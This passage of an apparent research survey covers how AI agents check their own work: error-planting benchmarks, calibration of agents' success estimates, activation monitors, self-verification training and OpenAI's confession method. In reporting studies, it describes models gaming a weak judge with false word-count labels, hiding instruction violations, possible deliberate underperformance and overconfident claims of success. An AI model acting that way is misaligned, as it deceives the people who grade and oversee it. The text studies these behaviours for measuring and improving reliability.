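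Litvak did not measure false alarms. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and found 66 of the planted errors. Many of the other comments may be right, because the original papers had flaws that nobody had listed. But a checker that objected to every sentence would also score well on a test that counts only the errors it finds. A fair test therefore also needs correct work, checked carefully enough that an objection to it counts as a false alarm.

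People who plant errors must also confirm that each change is an error. In *Verify the Verifier*, Houngninou (2026) inserted 564 bugs into four chip components to see which ones would get past a passing test suite. Excluding changes that had no effect on behaviour and those the tests never reached, 68 bugs passed every test. Further analysis confirmed that 41 of these violated the specification, by finding conditions that the original design provably met and the altered one broke.

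Repeating a few cases many times makes results look more precise than they are. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared AI code-review systems on eight planted defects, with three runs per defect. One version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14, a difference that looks statistically significant if all runs are independent (*p* = 0.017). But in 21 of 32 sets of three runs, the system found the defect every time or never. When Kwon treated each defect as one observation, the *p*-value rose to 0.0625, and no difference between the versions remained significant. The terminal-agent averages should be read with some of the same caution, since the 2,669 runs cover only 89 tasks.

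### From planted errors to an agent's own mistakes

Errors that people make by accident seem to be harder to find than planted ones. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions of published papers, and no model found more than about 21%. In June 2026, a month before the 99% result on CRED, the economist Alexis Akira Toda reported giving several models four published papers in economic theory, each with a known error. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). Four papers is a small sample, and theoretical proofs differ from the empirical studies in CRED, so the contrast with the CRED result is suggestive at most.

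An agent's own mistakes are probably even harder for it to catch than planted errors. The mistakes left in its first attempt are those it didn't notice while working, whereas it has had no earlier chance to catch a planted error. Tsui found that small models missed most of the errors they had earlier left uncorrected, even when those errors appeared in a user's message.

A planted error can also be easier to spot because, if someone changes one figure in a finished paper, it may no longer agree with the table or the conclusion. An agent that makes the same mistake early in a run carries it into everything that follows, so the finished work can be consistent but wrong. In a benchmark, the checker is also told to look for errors in someone else's document. An agent checking its own work in the same conversation has the further handicap of having written what it is judging.

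A terminal agent also has advantages over someone reading a paper, because it can run its program and has the context of what it did and why, while the reader often has only the text. Since the tasks, models and evidence all differ, the gap between 99% on CRED and 61% for the terminal agents cannot be attributed to authorship alone. A direct comparison would give one model two sets of wrong candidates for the same tasks, one with planted errors and one with its own errors, recovered by replay.

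Until such a comparison exists, a builder can use planted errors to find out which kinds of error a check misses, and replay to estimate how many it misses in real runs. Using planted errors to estimate the number missed can give a figure that is far too low. In the running example, suppose people confirm that 420 of the flagged candidates are wrong. The true detection rate is 60%, so there are 420 / 0.60 = 700 wrong candidates in all, and 280 are still undetected. If a test with easy planted errors had put the detection rate at 95%, the builder would calculate a total of 420 / 0.95 ≈ 442 and expect only 22 undetected errors.

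Litvak suggests making this kind of correction separately for each type of error. If systems catch 10% of one type, the true number is about ten times the number found. The correction doesn't work for types that no system catches, such as the seven deletions, because finding none of them doesn't show how many there are.

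## Measuring how well an agent predicts its own success

A check that returns only "pass" or "flag" doesn't rank the candidates within each group. In the running example, 550 candidates pass and 280 of them are wrong, but the harness can't tell which of the 550 a person should review first. If it has a probability of success for each candidate, the harness can accept the most likely ones, send the doubtful ones to a person, and raise the threshold for acceptance when mistakes become more serious.

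The escalation rule given earlier also depends on the agent's estimate of its chance of success. In that example, a review cost $5 and an error cost $200, so the agent escalated if its estimate was below 97.5%. An agent that reports 98% when its real chance is 80% skips the review, which saves $5 but carries an expected loss of $40.

### Good ranking and good calibration

AUROC measures discrimination, which depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration depends on their values. If the scores are well calibrated, about 70% of the candidates scored at 70% will be right. The table compares three sets of scores for the 1,000 candidates.

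| Scores | AUROC | Average score | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for each of the 300 right ones, 85% for each of the 700 wrong ones | 1.00 | 88% | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 30% for every candidate | 0.50 | 30% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 50% for one half (250 right), 10% for the other half (50 right) | 0.74 | 30% | 0 | 0.17 |

The calibration error is calculated on candidates grouped by score. Each group has a gap between its average score and the share of its candidates that are right, and the calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right candidate and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better for both measures.

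The scores of 95% and 85% rank the candidates perfectly, but a harness that treated them as true probabilities and accepted everything above 80% would accept all 700 wrong candidates. A constant score of 30% is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in choosing which candidates to review. The scores of 50% and 10% rank the candidates imperfectly but still help. If people can review 500 candidates, choosing the half scored at 10% gives them 450 wrong ones to catch, compared with about 350 in a random half.

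Builders can correct an agent's calibration if they know how its past work turned out. Platt scaling, a common method, replaces a score *s* with 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)), with *a* and *b* fitted to the known outcomes. If *a* is positive, the order of the scores stays the same, and so does AUROC. Platt scaling could turn scores of 95% and 85% into nearly 100% and 0%, but if an agent gives every task a score of 30%, the rescaled scores will also be identical and still won't help distinguish successes from failures.

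### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) measured both properties on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical change covers about 107 lines in four files. Three models wrote patches, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. It made estimates before the work, using the task description and the code, and after the work, when it also had the patch. It could read and search the code but not change it or see test results.

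| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were badly overconfident. Across all the methods in the study, they gave failed work at least a 70% chance of success 62% of the time, but gave successful work less than a 30% chance only 11% of the time.

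Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better, although the agent had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one task, which concerned a dark-mode setting for the web browser qutebrowser, the agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that the solution needed an exact internal name it had no reference for. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

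The pattern may still be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. The change is in the same direction for all three models, but they worked on the same 100 tasks, so their results are not independent.

The researchers also asked for estimates when the agent had taken 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.

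| Model | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop doesn't show that agents gradually recognise their failures. The averages for the two groups stayed within five points of each other, and Claude's estimates fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38). A harness that stopped runs after a large drop would have been at least as likely to stop a run that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but the size of its drop in confidence was not significantly related to the outcome.

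A live harness could not use these checkpoints, because it doesn't know when a run is a quarter done. They can also leak information about the outcome. A 25% checkpoint comes later in a longer run, so its position reveals the run's length, which is related to failure. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested a different predictor, which had an AUROC of 0.63 at 25% of the run and 0.57 at a fixed turn that gave it about as much to read.

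### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewer to look for problems in the finished patch before estimating its chance of success. In one case, a one-line patch added a field to a list in the software for Open Library, a book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that the code assembling the output would still leave the field out and gave it 25%, and the patch did fail.

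Bug-finding cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review, and lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points for all three models. When most patches fail, an instruction that lowers every estimate equally will improve calibration without helping anyone tell good patches from bad. The reviews therefore got better only if estimates fell further for the patches that failed than for those that succeeded.

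| Model | Predicted with bug-finding | Drop for working patches | Drop for failing patches | AUROC with bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 61% | 11 points | 12 points | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 5 points | 18 points | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 8 points | 16 points | 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the change was a uniform shift. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates did far better, with a calibration error of 0.01 against 0.30. Kaddour and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the curve on separate tasks, so the 0.01 may be optimistic. With an AUROC of 0.58, recalibration must also move most scores close to 35%, so the resulting reviewer is not much more useful than the constant 30% in the first table. For Gemini and Claude, bug-finding may have added information, but neither difference between failing and working patches was significant (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09).

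A team with a record of past outcomes should therefore recalibrate first, which takes almost no compute, and add bug-finding only if it raises AUROC on the team's own tasks. Polling several models is a poor substitute. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models have not been reliably better at this. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models estimate their chances of success after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All ten were overconfident, and the reasoning models were no better than the rest. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident, the opposite of what Kaddour and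 colleagues saw in Claude Opus 4.5. This may be because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the trajectory. That would fit the earlier finding that models judge work more favourably when it appears in their own turn, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

Overconfidence affects which tasks agents take on. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, with even odds that the model could do the job. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior after seeing its own failures and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts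 and earned more, although it got no better at telling which jobs it could do.

More recent models are still overconfident, to very different degrees:

- In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 was 13 to 15 points too high and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B 38 to 41.
- In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% for 123 answers, of which 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

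Tools may add to the problem. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search, which returns noisy results, systematically makes agents more overconfident.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent example of a model whose estimates of its own success rank problems usefully but are poorly calibrated. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Excluding those that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model put its chance of success at 61.7% on average, but it solved nine of the 87, or 10.3%.

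| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score of 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The ratings still helped rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714, and the 17 problems rated at 75% or more were over three times as likely to be solved as the others. However, the AUROC rests on only nine solutions, some of them to closely related problems. The model also picked the problems itself, which favours those whose difficulty it had underestimated, so it might be less overconfident on problems chosen by someone else. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds, using three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, that the scores help with ranking but need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities.

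An agent's average estimate can also match the actual result by luck. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents how long programming tasks would take them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both guessed around an hour and a half for most tasks. Claude looked well calibrated because its average guess was 99 minutes and its runs took 85. GPT-5.5's average guess was 72 minutes, but its runs took only 17.5.

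Tests of factual recall measure a narrower ability, which is declining to answer when the model doesn't know. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. In late 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for versions of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, but its published scores imply that it guessed wrongly in roughly 57% of the remaining cases. A model that knows more therefore doesn't necessarily guess less. Neither accuracy nor hallucination rate predicts how well an agent can judge a patch, because a patch's success depends on many actions and the agent usually has to deliver something.

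### Training confidence on outcomes

A model can learn to state better probabilities if its training rewards them. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give a confidence *c* at every step of ALFWorld's household chores. The reward included the term 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected penalty is

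E[(*c* − *Y*)²] = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Altering *c* does not change the second term, so the agent does best by reporting *c* = *p*. Training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success. AUROC in the first few steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, mainly because the agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained harder.

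A separate experiment on recorded runs shows that such results can easily mislead. Trained confidence reached an AUROC of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 in three environments. A predictor that used only the step number and output length scored higher in the first two, with 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80.

### Signs of failure inside the model

A model's activations might reveal doubts that its stated confidence leaves out. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) recorded the activations of three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on command-line, database and Python tasks. One method averages the final-layer activations at the end of each action, compresses them to 64 numbers and fits a simple classifier to predict success. Another measures how far the activations move between steps. The better of the two reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84 in all nine combinations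 of model and task. Token probabilities alone reached 0.45 to 0.70, and a calibrator from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), which uses confidence signals from the whole trajectory, reached 0.58 to 0.80. The study did not compare its methods with the agents' stated confidence.

They also had only one run per task, so their classifier could score well by recognising hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two software issues that one agent attempted ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run of the first issue a 10% chance of failure and every run of the second a 90% chance has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either issue, its AUROC is 0.50 because it gives successful and failed runs the same score.

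Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether activations in two open models predict success, using ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks. When they compared only attempts at the same task, the AUROC over the first ten turns averaged 0.51 for both models, where 0.5 is chance. For the model they examined most closely, they could rule out values of about 0.55 or higher. Predictors based on the agent's visible behaviour improved only slightly later in the run. Failures were also harder to predict in stronger models. Across 17 models, the weakest had a within-task AUROC of 0.83 and the two strongest were below 0.50, so better agents may show fewer signs of failure that a monitor could use.

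Activations may still help people find an error after a failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) presents a method that uses a language model's activations to score every step of a failed run, then picks the highest-scoring step as the source of the error. The activations can come from a separate open model that reads the run, so the method also applies to commercial agents whose own activations are hidden.

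A builder can use a score that only identifies hard tasks to decide which ones to give to a person or a stronger model. In replays with a fixed budget, ranking tasks by expected success per token solved up to 3.5 times as many as taking them in turn. Stopping a run early requires a score that detects when that particular attempt is going wrong. In the same replays, early stopping helped only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. The critic described earlier, which predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94 across tasks yet did harm when the harness acted on its predictions, may also have been detecting hard tasks.

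## Training models to check and repair their own work

A harness can give an agent better evidence and help it decide when to stop, but the agent still has to find and fix its errors. Developers who can train the model have tried to improve those abilities directly. The obvious method is imitation, in which they collect examples of a wrong answer followed by a right one, then train the model to reproduce the correction.

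Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, show how training a model to imitate corrections can fail. They sampled wrong and right answers to mathematics problems from Gemini 1.5 Flash, paired them, and trained the model on the pairs. As training went on, the model corrected more of a fixed set of first attempts it had written before training, but fewer of its new first attempts. Training had changed the mistakes it made, so the examples no longer matched them.

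A programming test shows the same gap between repairing another model's work and self-repair. Imitation training raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired from 47.3% to 59.8%. When the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

Imitation can also teach a model to leave its first answers unchanged. When the researchers added examples in which the first mathematics answer was already right, the model scored 55.0% on both attempts, and revision didn't correct any wrong answers or make any right answers wrong.

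### Rewarding improvement between attempts

The method that Kumar and colleagues developed, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, so the model always practises on mistakes it currently makes. Rewarding right answers is not enough, however. On the training problems, a model can earn just as much by getting the first answer right and repeating it as by learning to correct itself. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages:

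1. The reward depends only on the second attempt, and a penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model. The model can then improve its score only by changing how it revises.
2. The reward covers both attempts and adds a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If α is 2, for example, correcting a wrong answer adds 2 to the reward, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 3, while two right answers earn only 2. The bonus could therefore encourage deliberately bad first attempts. There was no sign of this in mathematics, where the model got 60.0% of its first attempts right with or without the bonus.

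On 500 mathematics problems, the model trained with SCoRe improved from 60.0% accuracy on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second, while the original model fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. Most of the difference arose because the trained model changed only about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 30% for the original. The share of wrong answers fixed rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. On the programming problems of HumanEval, the trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts. Leaving out either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain in mathematics.

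SCoRe showed early on that training could make unaided revision worthwhile. It trained models that are now old, for only one round of revision, and gave them no tools to check their answers.

### A teacher that takes over from the student

Agents that work at a command line can run their programs, so they have more to learn about checking. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* found that these agents miss many of their errors and repair only about half of those they detect. It also proposes a training method, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation, which trains a weaker model (the student) on the work of a stronger one (the teacher).

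1. The student works on a task until it has a complete candidate solution.
2. The teacher, GLM-5.2, takes over with the same conversation and the same files. A temporary instruction tells it to check the candidate against the task, repair any defect and check again.
3. The researchers keep the run only if the final result passes the task's official tests. They then delete the temporary instruction, because the student won't have it in use.
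4. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's part. It reads its own part as context but is not trained to repeat it.

Under the temporary instruction, the teacher must not take a test's expected result from the program it is testing. When a check fails, the teacher must work out whether the fault lies in the work or in the check. When the student's candidate is right, the example teaches the student how to confirm that and stop.

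The usual alternative is to copy whole teacher runs. Those runs also contain checks and repairs, but they correct the teacher's mistakes, which may be quite different from the student's. The researchers compared the two methods on three Qwen3.5 models, using the same tasks and number of examples for both, about 7,500 per model. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

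| Model | TerminalBench2.1: untrained | Whole teacher runs | Teacher takes over | SWE-bench Verified: untrained | Whole teacher runs | Teacher takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

On TerminalBench2.1, models trained with the new method scored 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points higher than the untrained models and 4.49 to 8.61 points higher than models trained to copy whole runs. On SWE-bench Verified, whose software issues were not the kind of task used in training, copying whole runs lowered the smallest model's score by almost 26 points. The new method lowered that model's score by 2.2 points and raised the scores of the other two. It may preserve more of the student's existing skill because it does not train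 the student to imitate how the teacher starts a task.

To test whether the source of the candidates matters, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of examples for the same tasks. In every set, the teacher did the checking and repair, and the researchers trained the model only on that part.

| Who produced the candidates | Tasks solved | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
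| Qwen3.5-9B itself | 33.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.5% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.8% | 5.1 |
| GLM-5.2, the teacher | 29.2% | 2.4 |

The student did best when it learned from its own candidates, which supports the argument about mismatched mistakes but doesn't settle it. Its lead over the version trained on the teacher's candidates was about four tasks out of 89, and its lead over the other two versions was well within the variation between runs.

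Training improved the final results in two ways. Averaged over the three models, the first candidates were right 5.5 points more often, although the training covered only what happens after a candidate exists. The net gain from checking and repair also rose by 7.2 points. After subtracting the right candidates they spoiled, checking and repair fixed about 24% of the wrong candidates before training and about 35% afterwards.

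That increase could come from detecting more errors, repairing more of those detected, or both. The study doesn't report a detection rate after training. Before training, these three models detected 66% to 72% of their wrong candidates but repaired only 24% to 33% of those they detected, so better repair alone could explain the gain. If so, candidates that pass the trained agent's check would be more likely to be right only because more of the agent's candidates were right before the check.

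### Training the check itself

Another approach is to reward a model for judging its own work correctly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. The model answers a question several times, and a program compares each answer with the known solution. The model then sees the question with one of its answers and must decide whether the answer is right. It earns a reward only for a correct verdict, not for solving the problem. Each batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because otherwise a weak model could earn most of the reward by calling every answer wrong.

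The researchers compared this with ordinary training to solve problems, and with a schedule that alternated between the two. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model size | Trained only to solve | Trained only to check | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

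Models trained only to check solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and they wrote less; the largest wrote about a quarter as much. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model detecting mistakes as it reasons. In support, they planted errors in partly finished solutions and found that the model trained to check recovered more often than the one trained to solve.

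Training the models to solve problems had a less consistent effect on their ability to check solutions. When they judged solutions written by another model, the share of correct verdicts went from 45.6% to 46.0% for the smallest model, from 59.8% to 55.2% for the middle one and from 64.5% to 68.8% for the largest. Training to check raised the shares to 62.3%, 65.7% and 69.5%, respectively. The largest model therefore learned to judge almost as well from solving problems as from checking answers. The study included no model above 7 billion parameters, so it remains unclear whether a frontier model would gain from separate training in checking.

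*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures coding agents' accuracy separately from their ability to detect errors. Its agent, built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes a repair for a software issue and a test for that repair. Part of the agent's reward depends on how many wrong repairs the test rejects, counting both broken variants that the harness makes from the agent's repair and wrong repairs from parallel attempts. The agent also loses reward if its test accepts a wrong repair or rejects a right one. For a fair comparison, each trained model wrote tests for the same set of right and wrong repairs.

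| Training | Issues solved at first attempt | Wrong repairs rejected | Right repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Reward for correct repairs only | 39.6% | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| Reward for repairs and tests | 43.0% | 87.4% | 80.0% |

Rewarding only correct repairs improved detection by 5 points, about a third of the improvement from the full reward. Pass reliability rose only from 26.8% to 28.5%, compared with 41.7% under the full reward. A team that saw only the rise in solved issues would have had little idea how much the check had improved. Pass reliability and the share of issues solved can even move in opposite directions. When the researchers gave correct repairs less weight, pass reliability rose to 43.2% but the agent solved only 38.9% of the issues.

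When the researchers kept the original model's repairs and replaced only its check with the trained one, the share of issues solved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%. Training also raised the number of automatic checks in the typical test from zero to 11. But the trained agent rejected only 74% of wrong repairs that independent models had produced naturally, compared with 91% of variants made by rules it had seen in training.

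An agent can also learn to check more often without getting much better at recovering from errors. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a Qwen3.5 model only for solving software issues. The share of runs where it reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. Among runs where a command failed, the share that still succeeded rose only from 63.9% to 66.8%.

### Whether the gains survive a change of harness

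A model trained in one harness may learn habits that depend on that harness's tools and prompts. Du and colleagues found an example in KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, a coding model that another company had trained from Qwen3.6. Its solve rate was 3.4 points higher than the original model's in Claude Code, the harness the company uses to report results, but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) found the opposite in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks in a simple command-line harness, then tested it in two harnesses it had never used in training. In Terminus 2, it scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with a published 67.4% for the original model. In Claude Code, it completed 5 of 20 very long tasks, up from 1. The reward depended only on the finished work, but the runs the researchers read suggest that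 the model also got better at checking its work. The original model tended to test only the cases its code already handled, while the trained model derived its tests from the requirements. However, the researchers compared pairs of runs only from tasks that the trained model newly solved, where good checking is most likely to appear.

The evidence for the method in which a teacher takes over is harder to interpret because the harness and the kind of task changed together. The researchers ran TerminalBench2.1 in Terminus-2 and SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, so the 9B model's small loss could come from either change. None of these comparisons includes a detection rate in a new harness, so a team that moves a trained agent to its own harness would need to test the agent's error checking again there.

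### Rewarding an honest report

Training can also teach a model to report honestly on its own work. An ordinary grader may reward a false claim of success, so OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, a "confession", with its own reward. After the model has answered, a system message asks for the confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on the task can admit it, keep the first reward and receive a second for the admission.

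The judge can be fooled too, so honesty has to be the easier way to earn the reward. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a hard programming task on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, a lie might again succeed half the time, but the model can instead point to the trick, which the judge can easily confirm. Honesty then earns more on average as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time.

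OpenAI tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted these labels. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

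In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Because this percentage includes cases in which the model behaved well, it does not show what share of its failures the model concealed or overlooked. In 1,000 cases, 44 failures would go unreported, which would be about 6% of all failures if the model had misbehaved 700 times, but 44% if it had misbehaved 100 times. OpenAI presents training the model to confess as a proof of concept that used relatively little data and computation.

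Later results were mostly encouraging. Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to admit failures it had previously said it was unsure about. On one test where the model had a motive to underperform, its admissions appeared to become less complete. Most of the incomplete admissions were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a consequence described in the prompt.

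Almost all the missed failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised that it had made a mistake. More honesty would not fix the second kind. Suppose the hotel agent has updated the wrong guest's booking but believes that it used the right reference. When asked to confess, it will honestly report that it completed the update, because the request gives it no new information about the records. The judge has no answer key, so it may reward this sincere but false report. The judge can check an admission of failure by looking at the problem it describes, but confirming that nothing went wrong can be as hard as checking the whole task. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the requirements it is given and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

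Confessions should therefore work best when the agent's record shows the fault. For example, an agent that claimed to have read all 240 files but opened only one could admit this based on its record, although these tests did not cover such long reviews.

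## Estimating reliability when the checks are unreliable

The operator of a deployed agent can usually see how many of its runs passed the agent's own check, but not how many were right. Suppose the agent in the running example made 10,000 runs in a month, and 55% of them passed.

That 55% includes right runs that passed and wrong runs that the check missed. Let *p* be the share of runs that are right, *c* the share of right runs that the check passes, and *m* the miss rate, which is the share of wrong runs that it passes. The pass rate *s* is then

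*s* = *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*m*, and solving for *p* gives *p* = (*s* − *m*) / (*c* − *m*).

With *c* = 0.90 and *m* = 0.40, the share of right runs is (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 30%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

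The raw pass rate can overstate or understate an agent's success. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the point at which the bias changes direction. With the rates above, the pass rate is too high for any agent that is right less than 80% of the time and too low for better ones. It also understates change. If the agent improved from 30% right to 50%, the pass rate would rise only from 55% to 65%.

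The corrected estimate depends heavily on the miss rate. Wrongly assuming a miss rate of 0.30 changes the estimate to 42%, and assuming 0.45 changes it to 22%. More runs on the dashboard would not reveal the error, because a 55% pass rate is consistent with all three estimates. Finding the actual miss rate requires grading a sample of runs with an external evaluator.

### How many runs to grade

Suppose an external evaluator grades 400 runs chosen at random. A typical sample would look like this:

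| | Check passed it | Check flagged it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run is right | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Run is wrong | 112 | 168 | 280 |
| Total | 220 | 180 | 400 |

The builder can use the sample to estimate *c* and *m* and then correct the dashboard's pass rate. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of that estimate as

[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²·*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*₀ + *p*²·*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*₁] / (*c* − *m*)²,

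where *n* is the number of runs on the dashboard, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of wrong and right runs in the graded sample. But the builder could also ignore the check and count the right runs in the sample, 120 of 400. The table compares the 95% margins around the estimate of 30%.

| Runs graded | Correcting the pass rate | Counting right runs in the sample | Combining both |
|---|---|---|---|
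| 100 | ±17 points | ±9 points | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±9 points | ±4.5 points | ±4 points |
| 1,600 | ±5 points | ±2 points | ±2 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many graded runs. For this check, simple counting is about twice as precise as the correction, because the correction divides every sampling error by *c* − *m*, which is 0.5. The last column uses PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the share of right runs in the sample and adjusts it if the sample's pass rate differs from the dashboard's. With a check this weak, the 10,000 ungraded runs add little precision.

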